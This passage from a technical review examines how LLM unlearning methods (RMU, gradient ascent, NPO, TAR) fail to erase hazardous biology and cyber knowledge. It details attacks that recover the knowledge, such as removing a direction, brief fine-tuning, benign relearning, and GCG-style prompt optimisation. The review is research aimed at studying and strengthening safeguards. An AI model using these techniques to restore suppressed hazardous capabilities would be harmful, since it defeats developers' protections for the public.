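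RMU did worst in every row, even compared with the model that had only learned to refuse. NPO held up best, which Łucki and colleagues took as a sign of deeper unlearning. But some of NPO's advantage may come from damage to the model, since its MMLU score was 52.1%, against 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the original model.

### Does RMU remove anything?

Arditi and Chughtai called RMU only "mostly" shallow because blocking the junk left 29% of the lost biology accuracy and 55% of the lost cyber accuracy unrecovered. They took this as a sign of deeper unlearning. They suggested that RMU changes what certain neurons write to the residual stream but not what activates them, so a neuron that used to contribute something useful in response to hazardous text may now write junk instead, and its old contribution is lost. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

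Łucki and colleagues report that accuracy on biology reached 54.2% with a single direction and 64.7%, slightly above the original model, when they allowed a separate direction for each layer. The remaining gap with a single direction apparently came from disturbance it hadn't captured, not from missing knowledge. This removes most of the reason to believe that RMU has a deeper effect on biology. The question is more open for cyber, because RMU lowers that score by only about 16 points, which makes the measurements noisier.

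Later work on other models has mostly confirmed the shallow account. A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, repeated the analysis on an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing a direction recovered 57% of the lost biology accuracy, while removing random directions recovered no significant amount. Training the same model on school maths problems raised its biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, against 73.2% for the original. This answers the doubt that Łucki and colleagues' ten examples, which concerned biology, might have retaught the model what it had lost. In the thesis, removing one direction from Gemma-2-2B recovered 74.2% of the lost biology accuracy and 65.8% of the lost cyber accuracy.

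LUNAR, another scrambling method that redirects activations in a similar way, has the same weakness. The LessWrong post *red teaming llm unlearning* reports that removing a single direction, found by comparing the weights before and after unlearning, restored every answer in the forget set. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly explains that safety training is fragile because fine-tuning adds a small, local change on top of capabilities that remain.

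The main revision is that multiple-choice scores probably overstate how much usable knowledge an attacker recovers by removing a direction. The replication on Llama-3-8B-Instruct also had the model write out its reasoning, though on small samples. When removing the direction changed the model's answer, the reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases, gave no support for it in 23%, and contradicted it or made no sense in 37%. Even on questions that the RMU model had answered correctly all along, 37% of the explanations were contradictory, compared with about 7% for the original model. So part of the problem is general damage from RMU that removing the direction didn't repair.

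None of this necessarily counts against RMU in the setting its developers had in mind. In a reply to Arditi and Chughtai, one developer wrote that the team had mostly been thinking of models served over the internet, where customers have no access to the weights and the company can apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model. The developer also questioned whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal.

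### Why scrambling resists prompts but not training

Scrambling works well against someone who can only type prompts. Li and colleagues tested an early version of their method on a 34-billion-parameter model using GCG, a program that searches for text that will make a model answer. GCG broke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500. They also trained linear probes on every layer of their RMU models, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing.

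Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, compared eight methods on the WMDP biology questions. They rephrased the questions as conversations or poems, translated them, removed technical terms, and added irrelevant text at the start.

| Method | Effect of rephrasing | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | No significant change | Close to original |
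| Representation rerouting | No significant change | Close to original |
| TAR | Little change | Reduced |
| RepNoise | Little change | Reduced |
| ELM | Rose to 57.3% with Hindi filler text | Close to original |

ELM was the exception, because putting the filler text before the question let probes read the answers from its activations too. The filler had therefore switched off the suppression inside the model as well as in its output. Jang and colleagues suspect that some of TAR's and RepNoise's resistance comes from lost ability. They describe RMU and TAR as removing knowledge more robustly than ELM, but the experiments with directions and fine-tuning don't support that claim about RMU.

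Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried to recover unlearned knowledge from an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first with prompts and then with training. Worked examples, translations and rephrasings all failed. On the questions the model answered, it never did much better than guessing. They then trained the same model on ordinary web text for 1,000 steps, and its biology score rose from 10.8% to 72.0%, slightly above the original model's 71.0%. The starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing because they counted missing answers as wrong. In their tests, 100 steps were usually enough. They concluded that RMU teaches the model a filter.

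The detector-and-disturbance explanation accounts for both results. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the detector still works, and a question about a hazardous topic has to mention the topic somehow. Rewording helps only if the model can still understand the question while the detector misses it. Automated searches such as GCG also struggle because they choose each change to the prompt by calculating how it would affect the answer, and the disturbance obscures that effect. This also explains why the probes failed on RMU.

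Prompt attacks can still work, however. Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to optimise text placed before the question so that the detector would not respond. Text optimised on only six questions raised RMU's accuracy across the whole biology set to 53.9%. This shows that some of RMU's apparent resistance came from attacks that were badly suited to it. The search required access to the model's weights, so an ordinary user may not be able to do the same.

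Training can change the detector and the disturbance directly. When the model is trained on forget text, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to shut off the disturbance, because the disturbance ruins predictions for every token that follows. Training on harmless biology text probably works for a similar reason, since RMU's damage to subjects like virology suggests that its detector also responds to some harmless text. It is harder to explain why training on maths problems works, because they should never set off the detector. Perhaps the detector depends on a precise arrangement of weights in a few layers, which almost any further training upsets, while the model's knowledge is spread more widely and survives.

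## Why can unrelated training reverse gradient ascent?

Gradient ascent leaves much of a model's stored knowledge in place and mostly weakens the steps that turn this knowledge into an answer. Other tasks use some of the same steps, so training on those tasks can repair them and bring back the forgotten answers. Experiments on language models fairly directly support this account of what gradient ascent does. The evidence that training on other tasks repairs the shared steps comes mostly from very small networks, and from training text that resembles the forget set in form.

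### How the three losses work

In ordinary training, the loss on a text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Gradient ascent flips the sign. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, write it as:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Lowering this loss lowers the probability of the forget text. GradDiff adds the ordinary loss on the retain set, with a constant $\lambda$ that sets how much it counts:

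$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

NPO compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its loss depends on $r$, the model's probability for a forget text divided by the frozen copy's:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right]$$

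Here $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating both losses shows that NPO's update on a text is gradient ascent's update multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

At the start, $r$ and $w$ are both 1, so the two methods take the same first step. As the probability of the forget text falls, $w$ falls towards 0.

Suppose the original model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.9, and $\beta$ is 1. The model converts a raw score for each token into a probability. Gradient ascent lowers the answer's score with a gradient of size $1-p$, where $p$ is the answer's current probability, and NPO lowers it with a gradient of size $w(1-p)$.

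| Probability of the answer | Gradient ascent's push | NPO's weight | NPO's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.0009 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

By the fourth row, the answer's probability is practically zero. If each method takes another 100 steps, each lowering the score by the full push, NPO leaves the probability at about 0.003, while gradient ascent takes it below $10^{-45}$. This extra decrease has no benefit, but in a real model it requires further changes to weights that are also used for every other task. How well NPO prevents these changes depends on $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, NPO's weight in the fourth row is still 0.77, so it behaves much like gradient ascent. Later variants such as sharpness-aware NPO keep the same loss and are designed to make its effect harder to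 disturb.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent and NPO to Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, over 100 successive unlearning requests at a high learning rate. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the retain text from 65.5% to 0%, while NPO lowered it to 37.9%.

### What changes inside the model

A feed-forward block works somewhat like a memory. Its first part compares the incoming activations with patterns it has learned and produces a coefficient for each pattern. Its second part holds one value vector per pattern, and the block's output is their weighted sum:

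$$M = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + \dots + m_n v_n$$

Researchers think much of a model's factual knowledge sits in the value vectors $v_i$. Suppose one of these vectors makes the word "Paris" more likely. A coefficient of 3 boosts the word strongly and a coefficient of 0.1 barely boosts it, though the vector is the same. Unlearning could therefore change either the vectors or the coefficients that scale them.

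In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested which of the two it changes. They used GradDiff and DPO to unlearn ten well-known concepts from each of two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and OLMo. They then restored parts of the original model, up to five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the predictions returned to the original ones, on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery).

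| What they restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, from the middle layers onward | Above 0.3 |
| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at best |

(Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between positions in the text.)

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because restoring a value vector has no effect while its coefficient is close to zero. The last row is stronger evidence, because the predictions recovered almost completely while the model was still using its unlearned value vectors, so unlearning can't have changed those vectors much. But the coefficients and attention outputs came from the original model while it was answering the same question. By its last layers, that model has already found the answer, so transplanting them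 also transfers some of the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the value vectors survive, but not that the unlearned model could still activate them on its own.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid this problem by running the transplant in the other direction. They copy activations from the unlearned model into the original one and check whether the original can still recover the answer from them. They repeat this with an oracle for comparison. If the oracle's activations at some layer lower the log-probability of the answer by 2.0, and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5, the layer scores 0.5/2.0, or 0.25, meaning unlearning erased a quarter of what it should have. Averaging over the layers that hold the fact gives a score between 0 (intact) and 1 (erased).

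Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures, and their own was the best at distinguishing models trained on the forget data from models that had never seen it. They also found that the depth of erasure varied with the type of prompt, even within a single unlearning method. Knowledge can therefore remain to different degrees, so an account of gradient ascent that treats it as either present or absent is incomplete.

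Gradient ascent also seems to leave the model able to recognise the forget data. In their survey, Ren and colleagues describe an experiment on TOFU that compared activations for forgotten authors, retained authors and authors the model had not been trained on. The activations for forgotten authors formed a separate cluster, far from the other two groups. If unlearning had removed the forgotten authors, their activations should have resembled those for the unknown authors. Adding a question about a forgotten author to an ordinary question also spoiled the answer to the ordinary one. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forget data act as a signal to suppress the answer, which makes gradient ascent more like RMU than its loss would suggest.

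### From 78.9% to zero and back

Xu and colleagues report one of the most complete reversals. They used gradient ascent at a moderate learning rate to make a model forget arXiv abstracts and GitHub code over 100 unlearning requests. Accuracy on the forget data fell from 78.9% to 0%, then rose to 78.2% after the model was trained on that data again.

Relearning also brought the activations back close to those of the original model. For each layer, Xu and colleagues found the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most and measured how far the average activation had moved in that plane. Averaged over the layers, this distance was 31.66 after unlearning and 1.04 after relearning.

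Only training restored accuracy. Five worked examples in the prompt, rephrased questions, a jailbreak prompt and quantization all left it at 0.03% or lower. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, has restored knowledge in some other unlearned models.

Training on unrelated data also reversed gradient ascent, but more slowly. The table shows accuracy on the forget data after training on different amounts of text, with each amount given relative to the size of the forget set.

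| Amount of training data | Forget data | Retain data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The model had collapsed, so this result answers the question in the heading less directly than it seems to. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure cut accuracy on the retain text to 6.2%, and the model could no longer solve a single problem on a school maths test. Prompting failed because no prompt helps a model that can't produce coherent text. Training on any general text, however, helps a broken model predict words again, and even a model that had never seen these abstracts would predict many of their words. Unrelated training does repair the damage done by gradient ascent, but much of the 65.7% may reflect general ability with language and code.

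Results from unlearning that did less general damage fit this reading. Xu and colleagues also tried WAGLE, a version of GradDiff that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget data. It lowered Yi-6B's accuracy to 27.8% on the forget data and 51.4% on the retain data, and unrelated training then raised accuracy on the forget data only to 31.5%. On Llama-3-8B, that accuracy rose from 42.6% to 49.8%. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but these attacks used only unrelated data or a limited part of the retain set, so they provide little evidence about what an attacker with forget data could recover.

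Gradient ascent can also do too much damage for training to repair. At a learning rate five times that of the main experiment, it moved the average activation more than 100 units from its starting point, and training on the forget data restored accuracy to only 2.1%. Xu and colleagues suggest that small weight changes mostly distort the output, while large ones compound from layer to layer until they destroy the underlying features. They sketch mathematically why this could happen in a simplified network but don't prove it for Yi-6B.

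### Recovering words that the training never shows

A better test is whether the model recovers a specific item that isn't in the new training data. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call this benign relearning. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of common first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the same lists, each cut off just after "Anthony". The probability of "Mark" rose even though the name appeared nowhere in this data.

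How often the pair came back depended on how strongly the original training had tied the two names together. After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in 100% of tests if it had been repeated seven times, 97% for five, 23% for three and 0% for one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the loss used in gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This suppresses "Anthony" and "Mark" separately but doesn't remove the association between them, so once the first name becomes likely again, the model produces the second as well.

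The effect also appears outside toy data. On TOFU, training on question-and-answer pairs that never mentioned a certain book recovered its title in more than 70% of cases, as long as the unlearning had been light. Further unlearning made recovery harder. On WMDP, the relearning data was paragraphs of general background knowledge, and GPT-4 graded the model's written answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The original Zephyr model averaged 5.92. Relearning raised the average from 1.67 to 5.2 after gradient ascent, 1.09 to 5.2 after GradDiff, and 1 to 5.08 after NPO. The unlearned models had been writing near-gibberish, so part of this gain probably comes from the models writing fluent, relevant prose again.

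Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works best on data related to the forget set. In the experiment with names, relearning on gibberish recovered the pair in 9% of tests, and relearning on lists of female names recovered it in 20%. But Japanese text ending in "Anthony" also recovered it in only 9%, while English text ending in "Anthony" recovered it in 100%. Both contained the cue, so the form of the surrounding text must have mattered too.

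### Why format can matter more than topic

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic. They first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose results had suggested that topic mattered. BLUR's relearning sets differed in size, so some gave the model more updates than others, and it measured recovery at a fixed point even though recovery rises and falls during training. When the researchers gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score from each, on-topic text lost most of its advantage. On Harry Potter trivia, Latin filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

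They then separated the two factors on TOFU. The target was the full names of ten forgotten authors, which the model had learned from questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in …?". One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same format as the target questions.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the on-topic set recovered none of the forgotten names, even though its questions contained them. Training on the same-format set recovered names after a few updates. In one comparison, it recovered 20% of the names after 11 steps and 80% after 23, while the on-topic set stayed at 0%. With so few names, differences of 10 or 20 points mean little, but this gap is much larger. Yoon and colleagues also trained an oracle on both sets, and it recovered 0% at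 every stage. The names the unlearned model recovered must therefore have come from its own weights.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the reversal to the wording of the answers, most of which begin with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Because the phrase recurs across the forget set, gradient ascent suppresses it many times, but suppresses each name only a few times. Training on other authors' names restores the phrase, and the model then completes it with the forgotten name. To test this, they typed the stock phrase into the prompt and let the unlearned model continue. It gave the correct name about 90% of the time, without further training.

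A second intervention, which reworded the forget questions in many styles before unlearning so that no single pattern dominated, supports the same explanation. The stock phrase then stopped working as a prompt, and after 50 steps of unlearning, training on the same-format set no longer recovered any names. This is good evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence that rewording would work as a defence, because an attacker could also vary the format of the relearning data.

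TOFU's format is unusually rigid, but two small tests on knowledge from pretraining gave similar results. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter text, training on trivia about other fictional worlds let the model answer ten questions about as well as it had before unlearning. Training on passages about Harry Potter did little, although they contained at least part of the answer to half of the questions. In the other test, Yoon and colleagues took a biochemistry article from the forget set, kept its sentence structure and replaced the key terms with nonsense. About 24 training steps on this text brought back nearly all of the facts. Training on questions and answers in the test's format worked much less well, so the model wasn't just getting used to the test.

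Both controls and interventions therefore support the explanation for text that shares the forget set's format. It explains less about data that differ from the forget set in both topic and format.

### Why repairing one task can repair another

A model with two weights shows how training on unrelated data could help restore a forgotten task. Suppose the weights are originally 4 and 3. The forgotten task uses their sum, 7, and unlearning sets both weights to 0. An unrelated task uses only the first weight, which must be 4. Training on the unrelated task alone moves the weights to (4, 0). The distance from the original weights falls from 5 to 3, and the sum rises to 4, more than halfway back to 7.

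The same holds for any linear model. The original weights already solve the unrelated task, so moving to the nearest weights that solve it can't take the model further from the original weights. The move brings the model closer to them if unlearning damaged the unrelated task, and otherwise leaves the weights unchanged. This would explain why unrelated data helped Yi-6B so much after a collapse and so little after WAGLE. It might also explain why 50 steps on background text failed to revive a memorised secret in the small model in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, provided that the edit had done little other damage. Language models are far from linear, so for them this is a conjecture.

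In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) looked for this backward movement in small two-layer networks. They trained the networks to recognise logical formulas made of several clauses, where a clause is true if all of its variables are true. Each clause stands for one piece of knowledge, and the first-layer weights show directly which clauses a network encodes. They erased one clause, trained the network on the others, and checked whether it could detect the erased clause again.

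| Erasure method | Runs that recovered, no shared variables | Runs that recovered, shared variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation into a new network | 0% | 6% |

The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. This method and gradient ascent both left the weights almost identical in direction to the original weights, while the distilled network's weights had a new arrangement. After gradient ascent, recovery was more common when the clauses shared variables, as expected if training on one clause repairs what it has in common with another. But nearly half of the runs recovered with no shared variables.

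Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations. Erasure might be so slight that any disturbance undoes it, or training on other clauses might push the weights back the way they came. To decide between them, they took the weights belonging to each clause and split the change made by recovery training, $d_f$, into a part parallel to the change made by erasure and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel fraction is:

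$$\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}$$

In the two-weight example, erasure moved the weights by (−4, −3) and recovery moved them by (4, 0). The part of the recovery parallel to the erasure has length 3.2, so the fraction is 3.2/4, or 0.8. Clauses in these experiments have four to eight weights, so a random change would give an average fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4. After training on unrelated clauses alone, the measured fractions for the erased clause were between 0.98 and 1.00. Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery mostly reverses the erasure and that random drift can't account for it.

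One possible objection is that almost any training may raise or lower the weights of a clause's variables together, because those variables all play the same role. Erasure would do the same, and two such changes are parallel whatever caused them. The measure also doesn't distinguish forwards from backwards movement, although the return of the clause suggests the weights moved backwards. The study therefore rules out random drift more firmly than it establishes why the weights go back, and its authors leave larger models to future work. Xu and colleagues note that forgotten material can also re-emerge after further training in image classifiers and image generators, so the effect isn't limited to toy networks.

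### A shared shift that hides many facts at once

Ordinary training can make a model stop recalling facts and then recall them again. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a small language model on invented biographies in two groups, A and B. The answers for group A (home towns, employers and so on) came from one list and those for group B from another. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and later declined slowly. The model saw nothing about group A during this training, so it must still have stored the facts that returned. Researchers call it spurious forgetting when a model stops recalling facts it still stores.

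A simplified memory reproduces the pattern. It represents the subject of each fact as a vector with a shared part and an individual part:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all facts, like the wording of a question, while $e_i$ belongs to fact $i$ alone, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Because of the shared part, training on new facts also moves the activations for old ones. To a good approximation, the activation $h_a$ of any old fact changes at the rate

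$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together and the differences between them survive.

The shift hides the old facts because language models rescale their activations to a standard length. Suppose the information specific to one fact has size 1 and the shared shift grows to 10. Rescaling (1, 10) to length 1 gives about (0.1, 1.0), so the specific information shrinks to a tenth of its size. At first the shift helps the model because it points towards the right list of answers. Later the model has to tell the new facts apart, which requires their specific information, so training removes the shift and the old facts become readable again.

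Interventions support this account. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the small model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also trained the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of real facts learned earlier. Recall fell and then recovered when the new facts were arbitrary. It never recovered when the subject of a new fact hinted at the answer, as a car's name hints at its maker, presumably because the shared shift remained useful. In both cases, removing the single largest direction from each weight update restored most of the hidden facts, while removing a random direction had no effect.

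Palit and colleagues trace this idea to work on small neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut in 1987, Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg in 1989, and Inman Harvey and James Stone in their 1996 paper *Unicycling Helps Your French*. This research found that networks relearn forgotten associations faster than new ones, and that training on unrelated associations can bring forgotten ones back.

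None of these experiments used gradient ascent, so extending the explanation to unlearning is a conjecture. It would fit the findings about format, because forget questions with the same wording have a large shared part. Gradient ascent on them should therefore produce a large shared shift, and varied wording should produce a smaller one. The separate cluster of forgotten authors on TOFU also looks like a group of facts that moved together. To test the explanation directly, one could subtract the shared shift from a model unlearned with gradient ascent and see whether the answers return.

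### Why refusal training is easier still to reverse

Refusal training teaches a model to give answers such as "I don't know". Yoon and colleagues compared two versions of it, including DPO, with gradient ascent and NPO on the TOFU names. The refusal-trained models stopped giving the names sooner, but they recovered nearly all of them within a few steps of training on same-format questions about other authors. The models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer names throughout this training. Łucki and colleagues similarly found that models unlearned with DPO regained more accuracy than those unlearned with NPO under every intervention.

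Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to purpose, since refusal training is meant only to mask knowledge and gradient ascent is meant to remove it. But Hong and colleagues found intact value vectors after both DPO and GradDiff, so the amount of stored content may not explain the difference. It may instead arise because refusal training gives every forgotten question the same new answer. In the simplified memory, new answers concentrated in one place produce a large shared shift, and a few ordinary answers to similar questions might be enough to undo it. Gradient ascent provides no replacement answer, so its changes may be more scattered and take longer to undo.

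## Does training against simulated attacks slow recovery?

Training a model against simulated attacks does slow recovery, but only by tens of steps in the fairest comparison so far. The best-known method, TAR, takes about 66 steps to reverse at a typical learning rate, compared with 30 for RMU, but TAR also removes much of the model's general ability. The knowledge appears to stay in the weights, and the training mainly makes it harder for an attacker's updates to reach.

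### Self-destructing models

The losses used in scrambling and gradient ascent depend only on the model as the developer releases it, not on what happens when someone trains it further. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed including that further training in the loss. They wanted a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do just as well starting from random weights.

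Their method has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop trains a copy of the model on the harmful task, as an attacker would. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that a copy trained this way does badly on the harmful task, while preserving the model's performance on a task the developer wants to keep.

The method was tested on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies with the pronouns changed to "they". The aim was to keep the model good at identifying a person's profession but make it hard to train to identify their gender. Even after trying 50 combinations of training settings, the attacker did no better with this model than with a randomly initialised one. Simulating 16 attack steps was enough to protect against real attacks of up to 1,000 steps. With no simulated steps, the method reduces to an older technique that only removes gender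 information from the current activations, which had no effect on the attacker's final accuracy.

The simulation was therefore essential in this case. But Henderson and colleagues measured only whether the attacker needed more data, and left how much more compute the attacker needed to future work. Blocking one yes-or-no classification is also much easier than hiding a whole field of knowledge.

### How TAR works

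Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted this idea to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. TAR has five steps:

1. Unlearn the forget set with a scrambling method that pushes the activations for each token of forget text towards a random vector assigned to that token.
2. Copy the weights and attack the copy with up to 64 steps of fine-tuning.
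3. Measure a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, which is low if the copy still can't predict forget text.
4. Calculate the gradient of this loss at the copy's weights, add the gradient of a retain loss, and use the result to update the original weights.
5. Discard the copy and repeat from step 2, for 750 rounds in total.

In symbols, TAR tries to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

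Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack starting from $\theta$, and the two constants balance resistance against general ability. The retain loss combines the ordinary training loss on retain text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

Step 4 uses a first-order approximation. The loss depends on the attacked weights, but the developer can only change the starting weights. Computing the exact gradient would mean tracing how a change to the starting weights carries through every step of the attack, which takes too much compute for a model this large. TAR instead uses the approximation that any change to the starting weights changes the attacked weights by the same amount.

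This assumption can be very inaccurate. Suppose a model has one weight, and each attack step closes 5% of the gap between that weight and the attacker's solution. Raising the starting weight by 1 would raise the weight after 64 steps by only $0.95^{64}$, or about 0.04. The update would still point in the right direction, but its effect on the attacked model would be much smaller than the shortcut assumes.

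The choice of tamper-resistance loss also matters. Henderson and colleagues had reversed the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss spike in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss then quickly fell again. They had more success with a loss that rewards entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible token the same probability. In one test on the finished model, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,100.

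### What TAR's developers reported

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked each model in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives their results for biology, including versions of TAR without one of its two stages. General knowledge means the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology.

| Model | General knowledge before attack | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack (average) |
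|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR, scrambling only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| TAR, simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TAR, both stages | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Almost all the resistance comes from the simulated attacks, since the scrambling stage alone can be undone about as easily as RMU. Results for chemistry and cyber were similar, with average scores after the attack of 27.1% and 28.6%.

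In the fourth row, the model trained without the scrambling stage knew a fair amount of biology before the attacks, and training it on biology lowered its score by 12 points. This is also a clue to how TAR works. Tamirisa and colleagues note that when a TAR model's biology score stays low after an attack, its general knowledge is low too, so the attack seems to have made the model collapse. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem, but they warn that the model could also collapse when an innocent user trains it on data containing some forget material.

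Resistance carried over well from short attacks to longer ones of the same kind, but less well to different kinds. One type of attack, which trained the model on retain data and then on forget data, raised the biology score to 58.7%. After the developers included this type in the simulations, the score fell to 29.7%, and the average across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

They also checked that the model could still learn harmless material. Training on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its biology score by only two points. But they used a learning rate of 0.000002, a tenth of the rate in a typical attack, and TAR also looked nearly unbreakable at low rates in the step-count comparison. The result shows that the model can learn economics, but it doesn't show that biology would stay hidden at a higher learning rate.

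### How well TAR's resistance held up

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of its attacks with the developers' code. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. For each attack, the best run raised the score above 60%, close to the original model's.

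Tamirisa and colleagues later found the cause. A fault in a software library had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented the data in orders the simulated attacks had already used. With the fault corrected, resistance was consistent for 500 steps, but by step 1,000 it varied between runs. Their paper now claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks failed. In those runs, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps and the loss spiked, probably because the oversized updates had damaged the model. When the attack began with smaller updates, the spike mostly disappeared and the knowledge came back in every run. TAR's resistance may therefore depend on unstable training at the start, which an attacker can avoid.

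Training on retain data alone also restored most of the biology score. This data shouldn't contain the hazardous material, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. Even without such training, an earlier release of the model scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's chat format and read its written answers, compared with about 25% in the usual test format. The developers traced this to material meant to be forgotten in their retain data and fixed it, but the new release responded badly to ordinary biology questions too.

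*TamperBench*, a broader test of safety training, found similar results. It measures whether tampering makes a model comply with harmful requests, so it tests refusals rather than hidden knowledge. For each attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the released TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored 0.18 on a hard general-knowledge test, against 0.45 for the undefended model. When the researchers applied TAR themselves, it lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others.

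Attackers can do even better by designing an attack around a particular defence. Rosati and colleagues report that one such attack defeated several earlier defences.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A much cheaper relative of TAR simulates only one attack step. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, adapted it from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique that other researchers had developed to help models perform better on new data. The model must keep a low forget loss even after the worst possible small change to its weights:

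$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the unlearning method's loss on forget data, which is low when the unlearning has worked, and $\ell_r$ is the retain loss. The vector $\delta$ is the simulated attack, and $\rho$ limits its length. To a good approximation, the worst change of a given length points straight up the slope of the forget loss:

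$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2}$$

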